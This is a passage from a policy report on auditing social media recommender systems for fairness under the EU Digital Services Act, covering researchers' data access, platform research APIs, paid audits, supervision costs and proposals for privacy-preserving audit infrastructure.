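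Paragraph 4 covers data that only the platform holds. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. For this data, a national regulator decides who becomes a vetted researcher. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a non-profit group that does scientific research. This requirement excludes most journalists. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge. They can work outside the EU as long as they study risks within it.

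### How an application for non-public data works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure for paragraph 4. Applications opened in late October 2025.

A researcher must first work out what data to request. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, and researchers may also request data that the catalogue leaves out. In a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described the catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers therefore still have to guess what a platform records about its users.

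The researcher then applies through an online portal, explaining why the project needs the data and for how long, what could go wrong, and how the team will keep the data safe. A researcher requesting personal data must also state a legal basis for using them and will often need a formal assessment of the privacy risks. The Center for User Rights, which publishes a guide for applicants, recommends attaching a diagram if the data will pass through several organisations or computer systems. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each.

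Applicants in the EU can apply to their own country's regulator or to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The applicant's own regulator gives only an initial opinion, and the platform's regulator decides. In 2025, Ireland was home to 15 of the 25 services on the list, so its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most decisions. The platform's regulator has 80 working days to decide, but it can take longer if it gives reasons.

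If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies which data to provide, how and by when. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide to the process, explains that the platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. The regulator rules on these objections. A platform that disagrees can go to court or ask for mediation, which can add up to 13 weeks, though the regulator does not have to take part in mediation.

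The regulator also chooses how researchers get the data. The platform may send files or provide an interface. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse data without taking them away. Whoever runs this system must give each researcher an individual login, record access, and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must explain what the data mean, and it cannot restrict standard analysis tools or order researchers to delete data unless the regulator's request specifies this.

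Researchers with access must apply again to add a colleague, extend the period of access or use the same data for another project. They also cannot show the data to peer reviewers, so nobody outside the team can fully check the results before publication.

### Who pays

The delegated act expressly assigns only the cost of mediation, which the platform pays. Most other costs fall on whoever has to do the work.

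| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Preparing the application, with legal and data-protection advice | Researchers and their institutions |
| Assessing the application | National regulators |
| Extracting and documenting the data | The platform |
| Storing files securely after a transfer | Researchers and their institutions |
| Running a secure processing environment | The act does not say |
| Mediation | The platform |

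The lack of a rule on secure environments could determine who can use the most sensitive data. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), only 39 percent of researchers said they had access to such an environment. The others would have to build one, pay for one, share one with other institutions or use the platform's. The platform's environment may be the cheapest for researchers, but its operator must log what they do there, so the company under audit could see which questions they were asking.

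Judging by the earlier estimates for re-scoring, computing power is probably a small part of the expense. Security, legal advice and staff time are likely to cost much more.

### Many plans, few applications

The Irish survey suggested that demand would be high. It ran from March to May 2025 and drew 116 responses, 82 percent of them from people at universities. Of the respondents, 103 planned to apply for non-public data within a year. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months.

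Many were not ready to do so. In the survey, 58 percent named a lack of secure funding as a barrier, 47 percent named the application process and 45 percent named the compliance requirements. Only 16 percent had full funding for their planned applications, while another 20 percent said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. In addition, 43 percent were concerned about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms.

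The regulator distributed the survey through research networks and asked people to pass it on, so it probably reached those most interested in applying. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the process opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the number that the survey's respondents alone had expected to submit in six months. Some of the difference may come from double counting in the survey, if colleagues each included the same joint application. Some researchers may also have been waiting for guidance, which the Irish regulator did not publish until February 2026.

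Paragraph 4 gave applicants no data in its first ten and a half months. In June 2026, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet sent a platform a request for data. On 16 September, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that regulators had not approved any application. The usual 80-day limit had by then run out for all 49, although regulators can extend it and often go through several rounds of questions with applicants. It is unclear whether regulators approved any later in the year.

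### Why one application failed

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi described how their team's data request was refused in *If at first you don't succeed*. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API failed to return, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

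The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved that they were eligible researchers or shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests. They had also given too little detail about security, why they needed the data for the period requested, and what they could publish without breaching data protection.

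Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the research. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they submitted documents that were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. Their data management plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

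Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure and needs more evidence than a grant proposal. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Teams that span several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for applying before regulators had published much guidance.

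This one team's experience suggests that the right will be easiest to use at large universities with specialists available to help, although later applicants have more guidance to follow. Among the researchers in the Irish survey, 79 percent had access to a data protection officer or similar and 74 percent to legal services. A small campaign group is less likely to have either.

### How much the research APIs leave out

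Public data under paragraph 12 are easier to get, but Seiling and colleagues report inconsistent application forms, delays by platforms and poor-quality data. Of the 27 people in the Irish survey who had used a platform's access programme, two received everything they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project led by researchers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, tracks what happens to applications. According to Weller, its tracker shows that many have failed or are still under review and few have succeeded.

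Researchers approved by a platform usually get its data through a research API. Bekavac and Mayer tested two of these APIs, Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research API, in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). They ran a test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and another on TikTok during the 2025 German one, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. When they looked for the same posts through the APIs, they could retrieve about 50 percent of the Instagram posts and 75 percent of the TikTok posts.

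The Instagram result comes from a rule that Meta has since relaxed. Researchers once had full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of their recorded posts each version of the rule would exclude.

| Minimum number of followers | Introduced | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.5% |
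| 100 | November 2025 | 2.5% |

Under the old rule, a provider-side audit would have missed the small creators who were most important to study. The current rule is much better, but Meta set both rules and could change the threshold again.

Much of the loss on TikTok may be due to posts disappearing from the platform. By 4 March 2025, about 23 percent of the posts shown to the test account were no longer online. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine how much each cause contributed, because the API does not report why a post is missing. Only 54 percent of political posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others, so an audit of political fairness that relied on the API would miss nearly half of its material.

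The APIs also return fewer data fields for each post than the platform sends to a user's browser. TikTok's API provided 17 percent of those fields and Meta's 42 percent. These figures are less reliable than the counts of posts, because the first comes from a July 2023 comparison and the second from a single Instagram post. Many of the missing fields may be unimportant, but some appear to record whether a platform has demoted a post. Those fields would help an auditor explain why a group's posts get little attention.

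Other restrictions make it harder to combine or repeat studies. Meta's library gives posts different identification numbers from those on Instagram and does not let researchers search by web address. An auditor with donated viewing histories therefore cannot simply look up the posts people saw. The library also allows only 1,000 queries a week, so checking 10,000 creators would take ten weeks if each needed a separate query. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through the API, so another team may be unable to repeat the analysis on the same posts.

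### The fine on X

The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X. The Commission found that X's terms of use prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves, and that its process for requesting access put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fine also covered X's verification badges and its archive of advertisements.

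The Commission also accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress in June 2025, partly about access to public data. That October, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. These cases all concern paragraph 12. How firmly the Commission will enforce paragraph 4 is still untested, because no regulator has sent a platform a request under it.

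### Privacy, trade secrets and security

While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller, like Burnat and Davidson, replies that the same companies sell data. This is a good answer for public posts but a weaker one for private viewing histories, which can reveal a person's health or politics and which platforms do not offer through their paid APIs.

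Academics have misused such data before. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a university researcher collected information on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. The delegated act reduces this risk by letting regulators keep sensitive data inside a secure environment. In the Irish survey, more researchers expected to request anonymous records of individuals (57 percent) than data that directly identify people (34 percent).

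Platforms can legally cite trade secrets and security when asking for changes to a data access request. Details of a spam filter, for example, could help spammers avoid it. But under the delegated act, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal. They can justify stricter conditions, such as a confidentiality agreement or a secure environment. The regulator must weigh how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions already prevent it.

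A dispute about the meaning of "data" could matter more. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to limit "data" to anonymous, aggregated datasets they define in advance. This would severely restrict fairness audits, because an auditor studying intersecting groups such as older women would need individual records or a platform willing to produce the exact table required.

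Companies can also take their objections to court. A platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act soon after receiving the request, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The first requests may therefore take much longer than the delegated act's timetable, but the rulings would settle questions for later applicants.

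### The UK and the United States

The UK has no equivalent right in operation, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create one through regulations. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set up an independent taskforce on researchers' access to social media data. The taskforce's final report, published in September 2026, concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers and set out steps towards a secure system of access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

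*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) gives a practical reason for the UK to act. Meta had recently agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, in a legal settlement that still needed a court's approval. The UK government expected similar protections for British users, but without access to data, nobody outside the company could establish whether these protections worked. British researchers can apply for data under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU, so it is of limited use for finding out how platforms treat people in the UK.

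In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a similar right. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. Platforms would have to provide data for research projects that the National Science Foundation approved. The bill would also protect researchers from lawsuits if they collected public data automatically and followed privacy rules. This protection could be as valuable as the data to people who run test accounts.

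### Whether the right covers what a fairness audit needs

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists algorithmic bias among the subjects that Article 40 was meant to open to independent study. The early applications for data access mostly concern other subjects, such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. In the Irish survey, 19 percent of researchers named fundamental rights, the category that includes non-discrimination, as their main focus, compared with 42 percent for elections, public debate and security.

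An auditor's strongest claim is to records of what people saw. The delegated act lists individual histories of exposure and engagement among its examples of data that researchers can request. Detecting the small gap from the earlier examples requires far more accounts than any of the volunteer panels had, but a platform could easily supply enough histories. The auditor could also use the sample-size formula to help show that the request was no larger than necessary.

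Auditors are less certain to get relevance scores. The act's examples include "data used to personalise recommendations", which could reasonably cover them, but a platform that does not store old scores can object that it does not have them. The auditor could instead ask for the ranking model and recalculate the scores. The company would probably reply that a model is not data, or that it is a trade secret. Until a regulator or court decides, auditors cannot be sure they can compare exposure with relevance.

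Under this right, researchers can request the results of past A/B tests, in which a platform gives random groups of users different versions of a feature. A platform that keeps some users on an unpersonalised feed, as Twitter did, might therefore have to share the data behind a study of political amplification. But the delegated act does not appear to require a company to run a new experiment at an auditor's request, as Meta did voluntarily for the 2020 election studies.

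Demographic data are the hardest to obtain. EU law gives extra protection to information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but the delegated act lets researchers request it if they have a valid legal basis. The larger obstacle is that a platform may never have collected this information. The act does not oblige a company to ask its users about their ethnicity for an audit. Researchers could request sex and age from users' profiles and estimate other characteristics, with the errors described earlier.

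A more accurate method would be to survey volunteers about their ethnicity or disability and, with their consent, ask the platform for their viewing records. The delegated act anticipates that researchers will combine platform data with other sources. The platform's records would be more complete than donated data and would include how long people watched each video, if the platform stores it. Auditors would still have to recruit and pay every participant, so a study of small gaps or small minorities would remain expensive even with the regulator's approval.

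## Audits by paid firms and regulators

Academic researchers have to apply for a platform's data, but a paid auditor gets access as part of the job. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform and search engine to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the audit firm. It must also open its data, documents, computer systems and testing environments to the auditors and let them question its staff. With that access, an audit firm could run most of the fairness tests described so far.

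### How the audit works

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the platform's duties, from handling complaints to keeping an archive of ads. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the three possible conclusions. "Positive" means the auditor has established with high but not absolute certainty that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor comments on its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements. "Negative" means the platform did not comply, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

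Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

Articles 27 and 38 deal specifically with recommender systems. They require a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommenders in plain language, tell users how they can change them, and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader and require the platform to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a fairness test would belong there.

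### Three rounds of audits

The first reports came out in late 2024. Ernst & Young (EY), Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting. In the second round, a year later, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

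KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
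| Individual conclusions: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual conclusions: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual conclusions because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 70 duties, and each has a 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, independently of the others. The platform would avoid a negative overall opinion only about one time in 76. A negative overall opinion is therefore weak evidence of how well a platform is meeting its duties.

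The percentages for individual conclusions also leave out every duty on which the auditor declined to give a conclusion. If an auditor declines to give a conclusion where it would previously have given a negative one, the figures improve even though the platform has changed nothing.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first documents from the third round on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. Most were about child safety and generative AI. FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub had failed in its duty to protect minors. The auditor rejected the company's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites.

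### What auditors did to test recommender systems

The results for recommender systems improved more than most. In 2024, between 13 and 25 percent of the conclusions on Articles 27 and 38 were negative, depending on the duty, and in 2025 none were. Auditors still commented that many platforms did not properly explain how they weight different parameters. KPMG also found that no platform's internal checks were good enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

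The amount of testing behind these conclusions varies widely. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* examined how auditors assessed six services in the first round.

| Service | Auditor | Main checks on recommender systems |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings |
| TikTok | KPMG | Examined the options offered to users and confirmed that they altered the system's performance |
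| Snapchat | EY | Inspected code and documents, and checked that the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems |
| Pinterest | EY | Inspected code and documents |
| Facebook | EY | Reviewed documents and one sample change to a recommender |
| X | FTI Consulting | Reviewed public and internal information, and cut back planned tests because the necessary experts were unavailable |

EY checked actual recommendations on YouTube but apparently relied on documents for Facebook, so audits by the same firm can differ in depth.

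None of the tests that the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes compared the recommendations that different groups received. They showed whether a setting worked, but not whether it worked equally well for everyone. But the institute looked only at Articles 27 and 38, and a comparison between groups would fit better in an audit of systemic risks.

In the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), auditors mostly examined procedures. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel describes how EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring the likelihood and severity of each risk. He found no clear sign that EY had questioned those criteria or assessed the risks itself. After reading most of the first-round reports, he concluded that auditors did not seem to have done any broad empirical testing.

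EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms can reproduce a programmer's biases and favour certain results. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel argues that suspecting such problems is a reason to investigate them. A fairness audit looks for the kind of bias EY described, so an EY opinion that YouTube complied with its duties is not evidence that YouTube's recommender treats groups equally.

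Auditors can sometimes avoid these tests because the law requires them to test algorithmic systems only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance, though they may also test without such doubts. When they use samples, they must take account of personalisation and effects on vulnerable groups. An auditor who wanted to compare women and men could ask the platform for the viewing records of 17,900 users who had stated their sex, which would be enough to detect the small gap in the earlier examples.

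Later reports may contain tests that these reviews did not cover. Tech Policy Press, where Scott and Jahangir write, has built a free searchable library of the audit reports and risk assessments. The library's search matches only exact words, so searching for "discrimination" would miss a passage about "unequal outcomes".

### Who sets the standard

The DSA does not define many of its terms, and the rules for audits do not say how to measure compliance, so auditors often use the platform's definitions. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY left the definition of ambiguous terms to Meta. Zornetta quotes a critic who compared this to a company supplying the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

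The definitions can differ a great deal. Platforms must make the option to change a recommender "directly and easily accessible". Snapchat defined "easily accessible" as available to all users. Pinterest described a pop-up on its homepage and a setting that users could later reach in two clicks. TikTok removed its definition from the published report. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem with the duty to let influencers label advertising. Auditors interpreted the duty inconsistently and checked it with varying rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant.

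Holznagel gives an example of what auditors can miss. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram users could not switch permanently to the feed without profiling. EY did not mention this as a problem, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what a real choice would require.

A fairness audit would be especially vulnerable to this approach. In the ten-post example at the start, group B got too little exposure relative to its number of posts but too much relative to its relevance scores. A platform that supplied both the standard and the scores could choose the comparison that made its system look fair.

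When the Commission consulted on the vague rules in 2023, major audit firms objected that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make audits harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. The Commission wanted to leave room for good practice to develop. KPMG still sees a need for more guidance on systemic risks, which suggests that the firms are not reluctant to interpret the law only because they want to favour their clients. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law anyway and disagree with one another where necessary, much as lower courts do, until a common view emerges.

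### The duties that auditors skipped

Auditors often gave no conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in the first round, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, including the same risk duties. Neither audit could therefore show whether the company had properly assessed the risk of discrimination.

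The firms explained that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. EY had stated that Meta cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the problem. In practice, the exception removes an independent check on the duties where regulators most doubt compliance.

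FTI Consulting did give conclusions on X's risk management despite an open investigation, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not provide it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO. An industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised its members not to give conclusions on many of the duties under investigation, and BDO followed the advice. In the 2025 audit, every conclusion BDO gave on X's duties was positive, with or without comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the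 number of investigations.

This sequence does not prove that X changed auditors to avoid criticism. The DSA does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, and other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. But FTI's successor was predictably less likely to criticise X on the most disputed duties, and an audit firm that wants repeat business could conclude that criticising a client might lose it the contract. Pornhub, by contrast, was still using FTI a year after a negative conclusion.

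### What a fairness test would add to the bill

KPMG, Albert, Holznagel and the Knight-Georgetown Institute compare what auditors did and concluded, but not what they charged. Without prices, readers cannot tell whether auditors tested so little because the platforms paid for a narrow audit or because the law did not require more.

The cost of adding a fairness test is easier to estimate. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the average annual cost of a permanent or temporary official as €237,657, including offices, computers and social contributions. At that rate, the nine person-months that Mosnar and colleagues spent on their TikTok audit would cost about €180,000. A commercial firm would probably charge more, but its staff might need less time because they would not have to create accounts, evade bans or collect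 data from a screen.

### What public oversight costs

The Commission can itself demand information from platforms, require them to explain their algorithms, and open formal proceedings. In 2025 it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four proceedings and issued its first fine. Recommender systems are the second most common subject of its requests, after systemic risks, by KPMG's count.

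This work cost €46.14 million in 2025, of which €42.56 million went on supervising the largest platforms and related tasks.

| Supervision and related tasks, 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff (about 138 full-time posts) | €21.15 million |
| IT services, outside experts, databases and digital tools | €10.97 million |
| EU Intellectual Property Office, for help with counterfeits and similar risks | €5 million |
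| Nine contracts for technical support, on subjects including recommender transparency | €3.54 million |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | €1 million |
| Preparing for researchers' access to data | €0.01 million |
| Meetings, training, travel and recruitment | About €0.9 million |

The Commission was supervising 24 services at the end of 2025, so it had fewer than six full-time posts for each. Those staff also had to deal with illegal products, election interference and the protection of children.

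The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is the closest thing the EU has to a public team for auditing algorithms. It is part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre and gives technical and scientific support to DSA investigations. It received €1 million, a fifth of what the intellectual property office received, though the Joint Research Centre may cover some of its other costs.

The €10,000 for researchers' access is also less than the full cost, because the Commission paid for the application portal's IT support from another part of the budget, and national regulators assess the applications.

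Payments to participants in just one of Meta's 2020 election experiments could have reached about $1.3 million, excluding Meta's spending on staff, computing and recruitment. The Commission paid the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency roughly the same amount for a year's work on every platform.

A larger budget would not immediately have solved the problem, because the Commission was short of staff in 2025 rather than money. It had expected to spend €58.22 million on supervision and related tasks that year but spent €15.65 million less, partly because it hired 80 new staff later than planned. The unspent money was more than 15 times what the centre received.

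The Commission's account of its work in 2025 does not mention any test of whether a recommender treats different groups equally. Its questions have had some effect on discrimination, since LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data after a request for information. But the ad audits described earlier showed that a platform's algorithm can deliver an ad unevenly even when the advertiser targets everyone.

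### The fee that platforms pay

The largest platforms fund most of this supervision through an annual fee. The Commission estimates its costs for the following year, divides them among the services it supervises, and adjusts each service's share for its number of EU users. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A provider with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing.

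In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million in fees to cover its work in 2026. Given the cap, the companies that paid must have made at least €110 billion in profit between them.

Platforms therefore pay for both their auditors and their regulator, but they cannot choose the regulator or replace it after an unwelcome finding. They can challenge the fees in court, as Meta and TikTok did for 2023, arguing that the Commission's method was flawed and made the fees disproportionate. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two private companies, SensorTower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, General Court, 2025).

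The court annulled both decisions in September 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it out in a delegated act, a more formal type of EU rule. The court let the fees stand for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission appealed (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026).

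At the end of March 2026, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat had 11 cases pending over the fees for 2023 to 2025. Some object to the Commission basing the cap on the profits of the whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The lawsuits had not yet interrupted the funding, because every company had paid its 2025 fee on time.

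## Proposals for shared access and infrastructure

Most outside auditors build their own access to data by opening accounts, paying volunteers or applying to a regulator, and the next team usually has to start again. *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025), a report that draws on five meetings of more than 120 US and European experts, calls this a "cottage industry". Several proposals would replace some of this separate effort with shared facilities.

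### A private interface to the ranking model

In their paper on platform-supported audits, Imana and colleagues propose an interface through which an auditor could test a platform's relevance scores without seeing any individual's score. To audit a job advertisement, the auditor recruits volunteers who state their sex and qualifications. The auditor then uploads the advertisement and a list of usernames for each group, without needing to tell the platform which list contains the women.

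The ranking model scores the advertisement for each person, with temporary factors such as the time of day held constant. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds a random number to each count and sends the resulting counts to the auditor. If 120 of 1,000 qualified men and 80 of 1,000 qualified women get the top score, the auditor might receive counts of 121 and 78 and measure a gap of 4.3 percentage points instead of 4.0.

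This noise provides differential privacy. One person can change a count by at most one, so a small random change is enough to hide any individual. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and more privacy. When ε is 1, the noise changes a count by fewer than three people 95 percent of the time.

Platforms already have much of the necessary software, because they let advertisers upload customer lists. But Imana and colleagues did not build the interface, and wrote in 2023 that it would require a platform's cooperation.

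### Why privacy multiplies the sample

In the earlier example, with a tolerated gap (α) of 0.2, an audit without noise required 450 qualified people per group. With noise, the requirement is (8/α²) × ln(3|A||Y|/δ), or 1,879 people.

The increase comes from how the proof divides the permitted error. To judge a gap of α, the auditor must measure each group's share to within α/2 of its true value. Without noise, random variation in who volunteers can take up that whole margin. With noise, the proof allots half the margin to the noise and half to sampling, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the required sample.

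The noise also adds another way for the audit to go wrong, which changes the 2 inside the logarithm to a 3 and raises the factor to 4.2 in this example. The factor cannot exceed 4 × ln(3)/ln(2), or about 6.34, and no realistic audit would come close.

For a single query, even a factor of four is cautious. If ε is 1, the noise takes up much less than half of the margin, so dividing the margin unevenly reduces the requirement to about 650 people per group, 1.4 times the number needed without noise.

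A factor of four is too low when the auditor makes many queries. Each answer reveals a little more about the volunteers, so the platform would set a total privacy budget for the auditor to divide among queries. An auditor who spread a total ε of 1 over 100 job advertisements would have 0.01 for each. The proof requires ε to be greater than α/2, which is 0.1 here. Below that level the noise dominates, and at 0.01 the same reasoning gives about 16,600 people per group, 37 times as many as without privacy.

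The factor also applies only to equality of opportunity, the measure Imana and colleagues chose, which compares the shares of qualified people who receive each score. Anyone using a different measure has to recalculate it. Under equality of opportunity, each person adds one to a single count. In an audit of exposure, one person might contribute 200 views, so the noise would have to be up to 200 times as large to hide that person, unless the auditor limited how much each person could contribute.

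Recruitment would be the main expense. If half of the volunteers qualify, filling two groups of 1,879 would take about 7,500 volunteers and cost $150,000 at the $20 per person paid in earlier studies. Without noise, recruitment would cost $36,000. The platform could instead supply a random sample of users who have stated their sex. This would cost the auditor almost nothing, but it would not work for characteristics that users never state.

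The interface would give outsiders the relevance scores they rarely see. It would not show exposure, which also depends on candidate gathering and competing advertisers, so equal scores could still lead to an unequal outcome.

### Detecting false answers

The audit works only if the platform answers truthfully. Imana and colleagues assume that it will, because an audit law would punish false answers and companies want to protect their reputations. They compare this with financial auditing, which is useful even though some companies commit fraud. A platform could also give wrong answers by mistake. Facebook once gave researchers faulty data through the Social Science One programme, which undermined the studies that used the data.

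Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, point out that researchers who get data from a platform must either trust the data or find a way to check it. A simple check is to submit the same query twice. If ε is 1, the two answers should very rarely differ by more than ten people in any one count, so a larger difference suggests an error or a change in the model. But repeating queries uses up the privacy budget, and a platform that always used a fairer model for audits than for its users would still pass this check.

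A better check is to buy the same advertisement, target it at the same volunteers and record who sees it. If the scores are equal but the advertisement reaches far more men than women, either another part of the system causes the gap or the scores are false. The auditor could not tell which, but would have good grounds for asking a regulator to inspect the system.

The regulator could then run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute tested a model on biology questions inside an enclave, which produced certificates showing that only code approved by both sides had run. The test took less than two hours and used an old public model and public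 questions as a rehearsal for secret ones.

An enclave could also let an auditor test a model on volunteers' ethnicity or health data without showing it to the platform. But a certificate about the code does not prove the platform uses the same model for its real users. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models and deleted records as a possible future feature. Until it exists, a regulator would need to compare the audited model with the one in use, for example by requiring the platform to keep a digital fingerprint of every version.

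### Sending the analysis to the data

Researchers have tried a related method on live platforms. The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, the coalition's pilot project involved the US and New Zealand governments, Twitter and Microsoft, and used software from the non-profit OpenMined. The published audits cover LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video site Dailymotion.

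The platform keeps its data on its own server and gives researchers a small set of mock data. The researchers write their analysis code, test it on the mock data and submit it with an explanation. If the platform approves the request, the code runs on the real data and the researchers receive only the result. At LinkedIn, the software also added noise for differential privacy.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that four researchers, three in the United States and one in the UK, analysed more than 80 million records in this way, about 70 million of them from LinkedIn. The mock data were sometimes misleading because they were tidier than the real data and had few extreme values. The researchers had to revise their analysis over several requests.

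OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that Dailymotion's recommender did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. The top 10 percent of videos on Dailymotion received 75 percent of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread attention more evenly. These results describe the kinds of content recommended and the concentration of attention, but do not show whether either system treats women and men, or different ethnic groups, equally.

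The LinkedIn result most relevant to fairness is hard to interpret. Technology, finance and law accounted for two to three times as large a share of LinkedIn posts as of US jobs. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias, but people in those fields may use LinkedIn more than other workers do. To measure the algorithm's contribution, an auditor would have to compare the posts people saw with all the posts they could have seen.

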